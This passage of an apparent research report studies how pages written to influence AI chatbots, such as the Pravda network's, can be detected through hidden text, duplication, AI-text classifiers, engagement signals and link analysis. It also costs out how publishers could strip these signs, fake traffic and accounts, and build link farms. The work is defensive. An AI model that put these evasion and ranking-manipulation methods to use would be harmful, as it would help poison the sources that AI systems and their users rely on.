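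Checking only whether text is visible, and not what it says, would flag a great many honest pages, because websites routinely hide menus, collapsed answers and labels for screen readers. The contrast test would also flag some readable text, because its cutoff is the minimum contrast that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, and plenty of pale gray text falls below it.

### Measuring duplication and publishing rhythm

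Pravda copies from other sites and doesn't need hidden text. To measure copying, a program can break two articles into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs they share by the total number of different runs across the two. If each article has 100 different runs and they share 80, the score is 80 out of 120, or 67%. The investigator chooses a score above which two articles count as near-duplicates.

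The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) looked for copies of RT articles in EU search results. It found more than 3,019 links to identical or nearly identical material on 316 domains. This count doesn't show how many copies the search missed. Reddit and YouTube were among the 15 domains that appeared most often, because their users had reposted RT's material. A match therefore identifies copied text, but not why someone copied it or why the site hosts it.

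Honest copying is common too. Newspapers print the same agency reports, archives preserve old pages and software projects publish nearly identical manuals for each version, so matching text can wrongly flag honest sites. It can also miss translated copies. The false story about Zelenskyy's call with Belgium's prime minister appeared in eleven languages, and a French copy shares almost no five-word sequences with an English one. An investigator would have to translate the articles into one language before comparing them.

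Publishing rhythm can be measured from article timestamps alone. An investigator counts articles per hour or day and looks for output that never slows at night, or for many sites that publish the same story within minutes. A simple limit on volume would work badly for Pravda. In the American Sunlight Project's 48-hour sample, the NATO site published 336 articles, while the sites for Cameroon and Guinea-Bissau published five and three. It would also wrongly flag news agencies, job boards and weather services. None of these investigations labeled a set of sites in advance and measured how often rhythm identified them correctly, so the method has no established error rate.

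### Reading sitemaps

An investigator can see how much a site helps crawlers by checking which bots its robots.txt file admits and counting the addresses and dates in its sitemap. Pravda's files made its pages easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of its intended audience. Any publisher that wants visitors from Google has reason to provide a sitemap. Chen and colleagues found that only 13% of popular sites used robots.txt to refuse AI training crawlers, so admitting them is normal. DFRLab's audit of Pravda's files did not compare them with those of ordinary news sites.

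How a page delivers its text is slightly more informative. Common Crawl can't read the articles on the Glassbridge sites, so their operators probably didn't design them for that crawler. If the crawler can read a site's text, that is much weaker evidence that the site was designed for it, because sending text in ordinary HTML is the simplest way to build a website.

### Classifying whole sites by AI-written text

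Detectors of AI-written text make many mistakes on single web pages, which are often short or full of lists. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) tries to reduce these mistakes by classifying whole sites.

One program collects at least 15 pages from a site, extracts the main text and discards pages that are too short, too repetitive or mostly lists and links. A detector called Binoculars then scores each page, giving lower scores to text that looks machine-generated. The program summarizes the spread of the scores in nine numbers, and a simple classifier uses those numbers to label the site.

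The researchers tested this on 120 sites. Half were human-written company websites and personal blogs, and the other half came from commercial AI website builders. The classifier labeled every site correctly, even when they trained it on company sites and tested it on personal ones. It then labeled as mostly AI-written 1,019 of 10,232 sites from Bing search results (about 10%) and 451 of 10,479 sites from Common Crawl (4.3%).

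The classifier's perfect test score overstated its accuracy. It wrongly flagged 16 (1.22%) of the 1,315 sites that Common Crawl had collected entirely before ChatGPT's release. If it made errors at the same rate across the whole Common Crawl sample, about 125 of the 451 flagged sites, more than a quarter, would have been human-written.

*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and two others, 2026) greatly improved the method and used better filters to remove menus, disclaimers and repeated text. In a test on 11,584 sites, including 10,000 from 2014, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of the 2014 sites and missed about 2% of the AI-written ones. A classifier trained on one page per site, rather than several, missed 15.2% of the AI-written sites.

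The researchers then classified 117,069 sites from Common Crawl. The share classified as mostly AI-written was 2.0% for sites that first appeared in late 2022, 25.0% for those from early 2025 and 20.9% for those from early 2026. The apparent fall may only mean that newer models are harder to detect. After the AI website builder Wix changed its system in September 2026, the classifier missed all 67 sites that the researchers made with it. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.

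The commercial detector Pangram correctly identified all 1,320 pages in a smaller test that included the new Wix text. But classifying 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 using Binoculars.

Counting pages gives different results from counting sites. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran a version of Pangram on English-language pages from Common Crawl, sampling 10,000 pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), about 10% of pages from the last crawl showed signs of AI writing, as did more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The share was about 10% on .com sites and 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

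None of these figures measures machine-directed content. He and Govindan found that 79.6% of the mostly AI-written sites in Common Crawl had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of other sites. The classifier gave the same label to two groups of sites that probably had different audiences. One owner had 18 sites on subjects such as recipes, with more than 290,000 posts and the same advertising account, and that business needs people to see the advertisements. The other group, of 32 sites, had no advertisements and carried links for a service that sells links to improve search rankings, so those sites were probably meant for machines.

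The method also can't label a site with fewer than 15 suitable pages in English, which excludes two-thirds of the Common Crawl sites that had any suitable pages. It couldn't have labelled the single-page sites that Guerra and colleagues used to plant invented claims.

### When most flagged pages are innocent

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the pages it flags if its target is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pages, or 2%, are machine-directed. A detector that catches 90% of them correctly flags 180. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 pages, that adds 490, so only 180 of the 670 flagged pages, or about 27%, are machine-directed.

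The false-flag rate matters most here, as the table shows. In each row the detector still catches 180 of the 200 machine-directed pages.

| False-flag rate | Honest pages flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 670 | 27% |
| 1% | 98 | 278 | 65% |
| 0.12% | 12 | 192 | 94% |

A 5% false-positive rate is realistic for some tools. The detector in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses a 5% significance level by default, so it can be expected to wrongly flag about one human-written text in 20. He and Govindan reached 0.12%, but they were detecting AI authorship rather than content meant for machines. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of pages whose intended audience is known, and without one, researchers can't measure a detector's error rate for machine-directed content.

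A second test helps less than one might expect because some honest pages tend to fail every test. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, 162 machine-directed pages and about 25 honest ones would fail both, and 87% of the flags would be correct. But if half of the 490 pages wrongly flagged by the first test were ones that fail every test, 257 honest pages would fail both and only 39% of the flags would be correct.

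Technical documentation is the most obvious example of content that could be wrongly flagged or removed. It is repetitive, often comes in a Markdown version and may contain text written for coding assistants. Some of it is machine-directed by this report's definition, so a detector could identify the audience correctly and a filter could still be wrong to remove the page. A manual on defending against hidden instructions may also quote the phrases that a hidden-text search looks for.

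Detectors can wrongly flag archives. He and Govindan's classifier flagged a website that hosts the Bible, because the text appears so often in language models' training data that they can predict it easily. Other famous texts could cause the same mistake. Archives also contain duplicates by design.

Mistaken flags may do the most harm to public data. A government site with daily river levels can have thousands of nearly identical pages, a regular publishing schedule, a long sitemap and hardly any visitors. If a developer's filter removed it, few people would notice, but a chatbot might lose the only reliable source on a particular river. Flags that are correct 27% of the time are useful for choosing which pages to inspect, but not for deleting pages automatically. At five minutes a page, a person could check all 670 in about 56 hours.

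### What it costs to remove the signs

A publisher that knows about these tests can change its pages. The table uses the article prices assumed earlier and, for rewording, He and Govindan's $300 budget, which paid for AI-written versions of 1,172 sites with about 15 pages each, or 1.7 cents a page.

| Telltale sign | Approximate cost of removing it | What the publisher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No search function, broken scrolling | Little or nothing with free website software | Nothing |
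| Clumsy translation | 0.1 to 3 cents an article | Nothing |
| Different text for crawlers | Nothing | Concealment |
| Hidden text | Nothing | Concealment |
| Duplicate wording | 1.7 cents a page | Repetition that may help a model memorize the text |
| Very fast publishing | About $7,800 a year in Pravda's case | The standing of established domains |
| Long sitemap | Nothing | Some visits from crawlers |
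| Recognizable AI style | Up to 3 cents an article | Nothing, until detectors improve |

The figure for fast publishing is based on Pravda still publishing about 17,300 articles a day but limiting each site to 20. It would need 865 sites instead of 88, and the 777 new domains would cost $7,770 a year at an assumed $10 each. Rewording every article would cost about $300 a day, or $108,000 a year. A government could easily afford both, and a small agency with a few dozen articles would pay less than a dollar to reword them.

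Tests for concealment are still worthwhile, even though a publisher can pass them for free, because passing requires it to put its claims where customers, journalists and competitors can see them and object. The other signs offer less protection, because removing them mostly makes the pages look better. An investigator who relied on broken scrolling and "BRIKS" would catch careless publishers but miss those willing to spend a few cents more on each article.

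Detecting such content can cost more than producing it. Checking a site with Pangram costs more than $1, while He and Govindan paid about 26 cents to generate the text of a 15-page test site. A search engine could reduce the cost by checking only the sites that its AI system is about to cite, but it would then need the results quickly because the user would be waiting.

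## Does human engagement show that a page is credible?

A page's readership might reveal whether its publisher was writing for machines, even if its wording and code don't. Unlike most publishers, someone who publishes for machines can do without human readers. Checking takes little extra work because search engines, browser makers and social platforms already record much of what people do online, though each sees a different part of it.

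| Measure | What it counts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Times somebody opens a page | The site; the browser maker, if the browser reports visits |
| Clicks from search | Times somebody chooses the page from a list of results | The search engine; the site, for clicks that reach it |
| Time on page | Time between opening the page and leaving it | The site, if it runs a measuring script; the search engine, when the person returns to the results |
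| Shares | Times somebody passes the page on | The social platform; outsiders, where the count is public |
| Comments | Replies below the page or below a post about it | The site or platform, and usually the public |

Everyone else relies on traffic estimates from third parties such as Similarweb. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network*, for example, used Similarweb and a tool that counts shares to judge how popular the pages citing the network were.

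Traffic estimators have to extrapolate from the people they can observe. Alexa, an Amazon company that published the best-known ranking of websites, said that millions of people had installed browser extensions that reported their visits. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018), in *TRANCO*, found only one such extension, Alexa's own, and estimated that it had at most one million users. Alexa warned that ranks worse than 100,000 weren't statistically meaningful. An estimate for a site with few visitors can therefore be badly wrong.

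### Many articles, few visitors

Similarweb estimated that the Pravda network's English-language site averaged only 955 unique visitors a month and its NATO site 1,006, Euromaidan Press reported in March 2025. The NATO site published 336 articles during the 48 hours sampled by the American Sunlight Project, a rate of about 5,000 a month, or five for every visitor. Many honest blogs have a thousand readers a month, but hardly any publish 5,000 articles in that time, so the ratio of output to audience is better evidence than traffic alone.

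The traffic figures are unreliable. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda* gives fewer than 1,000 visitors a month in the text but fewer than 1,000 a day in a picture caption. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Pravda Network* rates the network as a whole "High Traffic". VIGINUM's total for the five original sites in November 2023 averages about 31,000 visits each, though one visitor can make many visits. The operators have also moved sites between addresses, so an estimate for one address may miss readers who use another.

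Even an accurate figure wouldn't show whether a page lacks readers because its operators didn't want any or because they failed to attract them.

A large audience doesn't prove that a page is accurate either. In December 2025, hours before Jake Paul boxed Anthony Joshua, a Google AI Overview (the summary above Google's search results) included the claim that Paul had won. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, checked the sources it cited and found the claim in only one, a satirical sports account's post on Facebook, which is among the most visited sites. Popular sites can also be dangerous. Le Pochat and colleagues found that in May 2018, Alexa's list of the 10,000 most popular sites included four that Google had flagged for phishing or similar tricks.

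### How Google uses clicks

Google has used clicks in its rankings for years, and an antitrust case has made some of the details public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described a system called Navboost as "just a giant table" of queries and the results people clicked. For each query, Navboost counts how often people in a given place and on a given type of device choose each page. If most people who searched for an image-resizing library skipped the first two results and chose the third, Navboost would record those clicks, and Google could use them to move the third page up.

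Navboost covers the most recent 13 months of Google's user data, which is as much as Bing would collect in more than 17 years. A larger log called Glue also records what else appeared on the results page, where people hovered and how long they stayed.

Google's engineers are cautious about using clicks to rank pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains notes of Nayak's explanation of how the company ranks pages. An early signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. But people tend to click the first link because it comes first, so the signal would have kept that link on top even if the second was better. An engineer then corrected the signal for position. According to the notes, Google also avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are "easily manipulated" and a poor guide to whether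 people are satisfied.

Google may also use visits that don't start from a search. Two exhibits suggested that its popularity signal draws on visits recorded by the Chrome browser and on the number of links to a page. Nobody testified about this, and the court called the record uncertain. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) quotes passages from the ruling which show that user data also helps Google decide which sites to crawl and how often. A site that nobody visits might therefore be indexed later and rank lower.

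### What AI systems inherit from those clicks

Model training makes little use of clicks. Google doesn't train its base Gemini models on click data because it decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI gave similar testimony. User data may have a faint indirect effect, because it influences which pages Google's crawler visits, and Google takes training text from those pages.

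In retrieval, the influence of human engagement depends on the product. Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on Bing's ranking, so if Bing uses clicks to rank pages, they should also affect which pages Copilot cites. Gemini gets its web results from FastSearch, a faster and less thorough version of Google Search. FastSearch relies on a model called RankEmbed, which Google trained on search logs and human raters' scores for search results.

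RankEmbed turns the query and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close each page's list is to the query's. The model was trained on past clicks to recognize a good match. But a new page can match a query closely even if nobody has clicked on it, so its publisher can benefit from other pages' clicks by writing similar text. A page's own popularity may still matter, because Nayak's notes mention that RankEmbed also uses signals other than meaning, without naming them.

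The notes also acknowledge that RankEmbed can do badly on rare queries, while the court found that it had particularly helped Google Search with them. Both can be true because RankEmbed is one of more than a hundred signals in the full search engine, and the others can make up for its mistakes. FastSearch relies on it much more. Queries about data voids are nearly always rare, so Gemini may be weakest on the queries where false pages have the least competition.

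Search Engine Journal's *Google Antitrust Case* concludes that AI Overviews use FastSearch too. This is plausible, since a Gemini model writes the overviews, but the ruling mentions FastSearch only as a source of search results for Gemini models. The testimony is also more than a year old, and Nayak said Google was redesigning its search system around language models.

Popularity seems to matter less in AI systems' choice of sources than in ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. Google's top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the top source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. Part of Gemini's gap arose because 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC and CNN, had told Google not to use their pages in Gemini. But both AI systems still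 favored less popular sites after the researchers allowed for this.

The gap is smaller across all cited sites. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of the domains in Google's ordinary results were among the 1,000 most visited, compared with 34% for AI Overviews. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports the same tendency in most AI search engines, with ChatGPT as the exception.

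The invented pages that Guerra and colleagues published are more direct evidence. The pages submitted to Google appeared in 29% of answers, even though they were on new sites with no established readership. Whether or not those AI systems used click data, they didn't require a page to have had readers.

### What a place among the top sites cost in 2018

An AI company could respond by giving popularity more weight, but it would need a measure that forgers can't easily inflate. The public rankings of the 2010s were easy to inflate. Le Pochat and colleagues tried to raise the rank of their own test domains in the four main free lists.

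| List | What they sent | Result | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, through its browser extension | 12 forged page visits | Rank 370,461 | None |
| Alexa, through its paid tracking service | Up to 16,000 forged requests a day | Rank 28,798 | Subscription from $19.99 a month |
| Cisco Umbrella | Lookups of the domain from about 1,000 internet addresses | About rank 200,000 | Under $1 |
| Majestic | Links bought over two and a half months | A place in the top million | About $500 |
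| Quantcast | Visits from 400 invented users a day | 6,697 people counted, but no rank | Little |

A single forged visit could put a site in Alexa's top million, although only about a fifth of attempts through the extension worked. Alexa's paid service did worse in one respect, because it reported that the researchers' site had "100.0% real traffic". In *A Long Way to the Top*, Scheitle, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2018) got an unused domain to about rank 22,000 in the Umbrella list.

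A little traffic could raise a site's rank a lot because each ranking company saw only a small part of web traffic and most sites have very few visitors. Le Pochat and colleagues estimated that 1,000 page views would be enough to put a site at rank 10,000 in Alexa's list.

These rankings mattered because people used them as evidence of safety. Quad9, an internet filtering service, exempted every domain on Majestic's list from blocking while Google was flagging 2,162 of them as potentially harmful. A forger who got a site onto the list could have kept Quad9 from blocking it.

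Amazon closed Alexa in 2022. Many researchers now use Tranco, which Le Pochat and colleagues built as a replacement and which supplied the popularity ranks for the Grossman study. In its original form, Tranco combined the four older lists over 30 days and gave a site 1/*r* points for each day at rank *r* on a list. A forger who held rank 28,798 for the whole month on only one list would get the same score as a site ranked about 115,000 on all four. Holding that rank for only one day would divide the score by 30. Le Pochat and colleagues claim that reaching a given rank in Tranco takes at least four times the effort needed on a single list. That rules out the easiest tricks, but manipulating a single list takes so little effort that four times as much is still feasible.

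### What accounts, views and comments cost now

Shares and comments should be harder to fake, since they usually require an account and most platforms send a code to a phone number before opening one. Sellers of fake accounts get around this with racks of SIM cards, and their prices are public. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

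| Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

The price of verifying an account depends even more on the country than on the platform. The average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Japan's high price does little to protect Japanese readers on a platform where an account registered in one country can post about another.

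Cheap accounts don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large seller worked 21% of the time, while those from another worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, because platforms have learned to recognize virtual numbers.

A customer who only wants the appearance of attention can buy it without running any accounts. In a 2022 study by one of the same researchers, about €10 bought 90,000 views or 200 comments for a typical social media post, so a comment cost five cents, as much as 450 views. Either purchase is trivial next to a GEO agency's $520 quarterly fee. Prices may have changed since 2022, and visits to a website may cost more than views of a post, but prices would have to rise enormously to deter anyone.

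### Visitors that only look human

A platform or search engine can try to discard fake visits, but commercial detection tools were already missing about half of them before AI agents became common. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) reports on 507,080 visits that 20 bot services made to a test site in late 2023. One detection product, DataDome, caught 55% of the visits, and another, BotD, caught 47%.

AI browsing agents are harder to recognize because they operate a real browser, sometimes on the user's own computer. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a site where visitors booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did the same tasks. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

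The researchers' own classifier detected all seven agents from how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Some agents pasted a whole answer at once or jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the screen. However, the researchers had trained the classifier on visits from those same agents, and they warn that future agents may behave more like people.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for six agents. Some got past every defense on the test sites, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Yet the researchers could distinguish all six from people by combining details of the network connection, the page request and the browser, and attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot. Their human traffic came from their own machines, so the study can't show how often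 the method would mistake a person with an unusual browser for a bot.

Good detection of fake visits helps only if whoever counts the visits wants an accurate total. A site owner who has bought 10,000 visits won't install software to remove them from the count. An AI company should therefore ignore the traffic figures a site reports about itself and rely on visits the company can observe directly.

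A measure of human engagement would also need a rule for visits by agents that work for real people. If somebody asks an agent to compare hotels, each hotel's page gets an automated visit that reflects human interest. Discarding such visits would undercount the audience, but counting them would make it easy for forgers to pass off their bots as users' agents.

### Honest pages without readers

Wikipedia wanted an accurate count of its human visitors but still miscounted them for a while. In May 2025 its traffic from Brazil rose sharply, and the Wikimedia Foundation found that the new visitors were bots built to look human. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, the foundation's corrected figures showed that human visits, which had seemed to be holding up, had fallen by about 8%. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the foundation's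 methods of detecting bots have changed over time.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation attributes the decline partly to chatbots and search summaries that answer questions with Wikipedia's material. If that is right, a credibility test that treated falling traffic as a warning would have marked Wikipedia down partly because AI systems were using its content.

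Other sites probably face larger losses from search. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries. Pew found that people clicked in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. If the summaries caused that whole gap, they would cut the overall click rate from 15% to about 11.4%, a fall of roughly a quarter. That estimate is probably too high, because summaries may appear mainly for questions that need no further reading.

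Suppose a search engine treats any site with fewer than 1,000 visitors a month as untrustworthy. Pravda's English site, with 955, would fail. An honest site with 1,300 visitors would pass today, but after losing a quarter of them it would have 975 and fail too. Pravda's site would need only 45 more visitors to pass, which would cost half a cent at the 2022 price of views.

Many specialist pages would fail a test of human engagement however the web changed. Nayak has acknowledged that some relevant pages may have no clicks, according to iPullRank's *Is Google Still Poised to Win the AI Race?*. Stripe's plain-text documentation and a government's daily river levels are likely examples. Judging by figures from Kirsten and colleagues, about 15% of the domains in AI Overviews fall outside the million most visited, as do 11% of those in Google's ordinary results. A rule that admitted only the top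 million would remove all of these domains, and nobody has measured how many of them are honest.

Such a rule would also let through bad pages on popular sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined pages that four AI search engines had cited and judged 61 of 520 Reddit pages highly likely to be AI-generated. Those pages may still be accurate, but Reddit's huge readership isn't evidence that anyone had checked them.

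### Readers with a history

A visit is more convincing if it comes from someone who has used the same account for years. Le Pochat and colleagues suggested that Alexa accept traffic reports only from people with an Amazon account. A forger would then have to open a great many accounts without Amazon noticing, while an ordinary person would need only one.

Building up an account's history costs much more than verifying the account. Suppose a forger wants 1,000 accounts with believable activity over the 13 months that Navboost covers. Verifying them at ten cents each would cost $100. Keeping each one active at an assumed $1 a month would bring the total to $13,100. The forger would also have to start more than a year in advance.

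A seller could spread that cost by renting the same accounts to 100 customers, at $131 each. But then the same 1,000 people would appear to be devoted readers of a wristband maker, a law firm and a propaganda site, a pattern a search engine could look for. Stolen accounts are a more serious weakness, because they come with a real person's history. The Cambridge researchers also found small vendors that resell existing accounts or build them up by hand.

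Few companies have the data to run this kind of check. Google can see searches, clicks and some browser activity, while a new AI search company may see only what its own users do. The court ordered Google to share some of its click data with qualified competitors, but only after applying privacy measures. If those measures remove the link between a click and a long-standing account, competitors will get the part of the data that is easiest to fake.

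### What engagement can still separate

Total traffic, view counts and comment counts are no longer useful signals, because anyone can buy them for a few dollars. Repeated visits from long-standing accounts are still useful when the company judging the page has observed them itself. They can distinguish a site with a real audience from one with a bought audience, but they don't show whether the site is accurate. A popular propaganda outlet such as RT would pass easily.

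The lack of an audience is weaker evidence. It justifies a closer look when a site publishes thousands of news articles a month for almost nobody, since a genuine news business couldn't survive that way. It means very little for documentation, public data or a new site. A search engine should therefore count genuine readership in a page's favor but not penalize a page for lacking it.

This policy is fair to specialist pages, but it offers little protection in a data void. When GDI asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, hardly any reporting on the question existed. If an accurate local report and a false one each have a dozen readers, engagement gives an AI system no reason to prefer either.

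## Do links from other sites show that a page is credible?

A link should be better evidence than a visit, because somebody has to put it on a page where anyone can inspect it. Google's founders built their search engine on this idea. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) introduced their method, PageRank, as a measure of the "human interest and attention" that web pages receive. But a publisher that writes for machines can make as many links as it likes, so a link's value as evidence depends on who made it.

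### A reader who clicks at random

A page's PageRank score is the share of time that an imaginary reader, clicking through the web, would spend there in the long run. On each page, the reader follows one of the links at random with probability *c*, usually set to 0.85. Otherwise the reader jumps to a page picked at random from all *n* pages on the web.

A page that nobody links to gets only the random jumps, so its score is (1 − *c*)/*n*, or 0.15/*n*. The scores of all pages add up to 1, so the average is 1/*n*. Each link to a page adds *c* times the linking page's score, divided by the number of links on the linking page. A page that scores 100/*n* and has ten links passes 8.5/*n* to each page it links to. If it had 1,000 links, each would pass on 0.085/*n*, which is less than a page gets from the random jumps.

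### What a link farm gains

Every page gets those random jumps, whether or not anyone values it, so somebody who makes many pages can collect a little score on each and send it all to one target. This arrangement is called a link farm. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out how much the target gains.

Suppose that *k* supporting pages link only to the target, and that the target links back to all of them. Let *t* be the target's score, *b* the score of each supporting page and *L* the score that reaches the target through links from outside the farm. Each supporting page gets an equal share of what the target passes on, plus its random jumps:

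*b* = *ct*/*k* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

The target gets *L*, everything the *k* supporting pages pass on, and its own random jumps:

*t* = *L* + *ckb* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = [*L* + (1 − *c*)(*ck* + 1)/*n*] / (1 − *c*²)

With *c* = 0.85, 1,000 supporting pages and no outside links, the target scores about 460/*n*, roughly 3,000 times the score of a page with no links. The whole farm scores 1,001/*n*, the same as 1,001 average pages, but the target has almost half of that. Each extra supporting page adds 0.46/*n* to the target's score.

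Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. They also found that farm owners gain by cooperating. If the owners of two 1,000-page farms link their targets to each other instead of back to the supporting pages, each target's score rises from 460/*n* to 851/*n*.

At three cents an article, the text for 1,000 pages would cost $30. A search engine can raise the forger's costs by scoring whole sites instead of pages, because the forger then needs 1,000 domains, which would cost $10,000 a year at an assumed $10 each.

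### Letting the jumps land only on trusted sites

The farm's own contribution comes entirely from random jumps that land on its pages. A search engine can remove it by choosing a set of trusted pages, called seeds, and letting the reader jump only to those. The two (1 − *c*)/*n* terms then disappear, which leaves:

*t* = *L* / (1 − *c*²)

With *c* = 0.85, the target scores about 3.6 times *L*, because score circulates between the target and its supporters. The number of supporters no longer matters, so one page that links back gives the same factor as a thousand. The target scores zero unless it gets a link from an outside page that has some trust. An honest site gets much the same benefit from the links among its own pages.

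Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They examined 1,250 candidate seeds by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable organization such as a government body, a university or a company. To compare TrustRank with ordinary PageRank, they ranked the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. They then divided the TrustRank ranking into groups of the same sizes and checked a sample of sites for spam.

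PageRank's second group contained only the 665 sites ranked just below the top 86, yet almost 20% of its usable sample was spam. TrustRank's top five groups had almost none. TrustRank did much less well further down. In its top ten groups, 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups contained only 55% of the good sites. One of the researchers did all the checking, and he was looking for attempts to deceive search engines, so a propaganda outlet with honest links could have passed.

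The method also gave zero trust to the more than 13 million sites (over 40% of the total) that had no links from other sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this mattered little because such sites rank low anyway. That is reasonable when a search has plenty of good results, but in a data void the only accurate page may be one nobody has linked to.

Comparing the two scores can also expose link farms. A page that scores well under ordinary PageRank but loses nearly all of its score when the jumps are restricted probably ranks well because of a farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that a detector based on this comparison flagged 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and that about 95% of those flagged were the targets of very large farms. The 95% figure doesn't measure how many farms the detector missed. By design, the detector misses a target that gets most of its score from real sites.

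Those outside links become very valuable when scores start from trusted seed sites. With 178 seeds and 31 million sites, a seed that links to 100 others passes at least 222/*n* to each. The farm's circulation could turn that into about 800/*n*, which is more than 1,000 supporting pages produced under ordinary PageRank. But trust fades quickly with distance from the seeds. If a site that received 222/*n* links to 100 others, each gets only about 1.9/*n*. A forger would need nearly 120 of these second-hand links to match one from a seed.

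### Links that Pravda didn't have to buy

TrustRank relies on good sites seldom linking to bad ones. The Pravda network shows how exceptions arise without anyone buying a link. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), identified 919 sites outside the network that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD researchers then read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English.

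They judged that 81% of these pages treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Another 11% mentioned its Russian origin but not the influence operation behind it, and 5% had the link somewhere peripheral, such as a comment section. Only 3% explained what Pravda was and challenged its content.

More than three-quarters of the pages were on sites that mainly publish commentary, including personal blogs. But 34 sites with over a million visits a month linked to Pravda as a reliable source, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Another 15 sites of that size, including *The Washington Post* and Newsweek, noted only its Russian origin. NewsGuard was the only site that large to give the proper context.

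About 40% of the linking pages had Russia or Ukraine in the headline. ISD suggests that their writers found Pravda while looking for sources, which is likely given how much the network publishes on both countries. A writer who wants a Russian official's exact words may find them on a Pravda site that copied them from TASS. The quotation may be accurate, since ISD recorded how each page presented its source but did not record whether the linked article was true. Most of these links therefore seem to result from carelessness about sources, but a search engine that counts links would still add them to Pravda's score.

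The links on Wikipedia fit this explanation too, since many of them seem to come from editors who needed a source for a local event. DFRLab counted 1,907 links, including 922 in the Russian edition, 580 in the Ukrainian and 133 in the English. Crimea News, the network's oldest site, received the most. DFRLab instead suspects that these sources were used strategically to shape the historical record, but the Ukrainian articles often documented Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operative would hardly want to publicize.

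Links from Wikipedia should also raise a site's search ranking less than the same number of ordinary links would. Wikipedia labels its external links "nofollow", a request that search engines not treat them as endorsements. People and AI systems reading an article can still follow its citations, and other writers may copy them without the label.

On X, volunteers use Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. DFRLab found 153 notes that cited Pravda sites between late 2023 and early 2025. Most cited them to debunk a claim or point out its Russian source, rather than to support it. About 110 gave evidence against the claim, and about 70 called something fake or fabricated.

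### Why a rebuttal counts as an endorsement

PageRank calculates a page's score from the scores of the pages that link to it and the number of links on each of those pages. It ignores the words around a link, and no link can lower a score, so a fact-checker who writes "this story is false" and links to the story raises its score.

A link from a rebuttal can raise a page's score more than links from many endorsements. Suppose a fact-checking site scores 1,000/*n* and has 20 links, one of them to a false story. That link passes on 42.5/*n*. Fifty blogs that endorse the story, each with a score of 1/*n* and 20 links, would together pass on about 2.1/*n*.

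ISD's figures suggest that rebuttals get more attention per page. ISD reports that pages which treated Pravda as credible drew more than 22,000 shares and other reactions on social media, while pages that gave proper context drew about 9,500, and it calls the second group less popular. But that group had only about nine pages, compared with about 245 in the first, so the average was around 1,000 reactions for a page with proper context and 90 for one without.

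Trusted seeds could make this problem worse, because universities, research institutes and fact-checkers are obvious choices. The Atlantic Council, which DFRLab is part of, linked to Pravda to expose it, for example. If it were a seed, it would pass trust directly to the sites it was warning people about.

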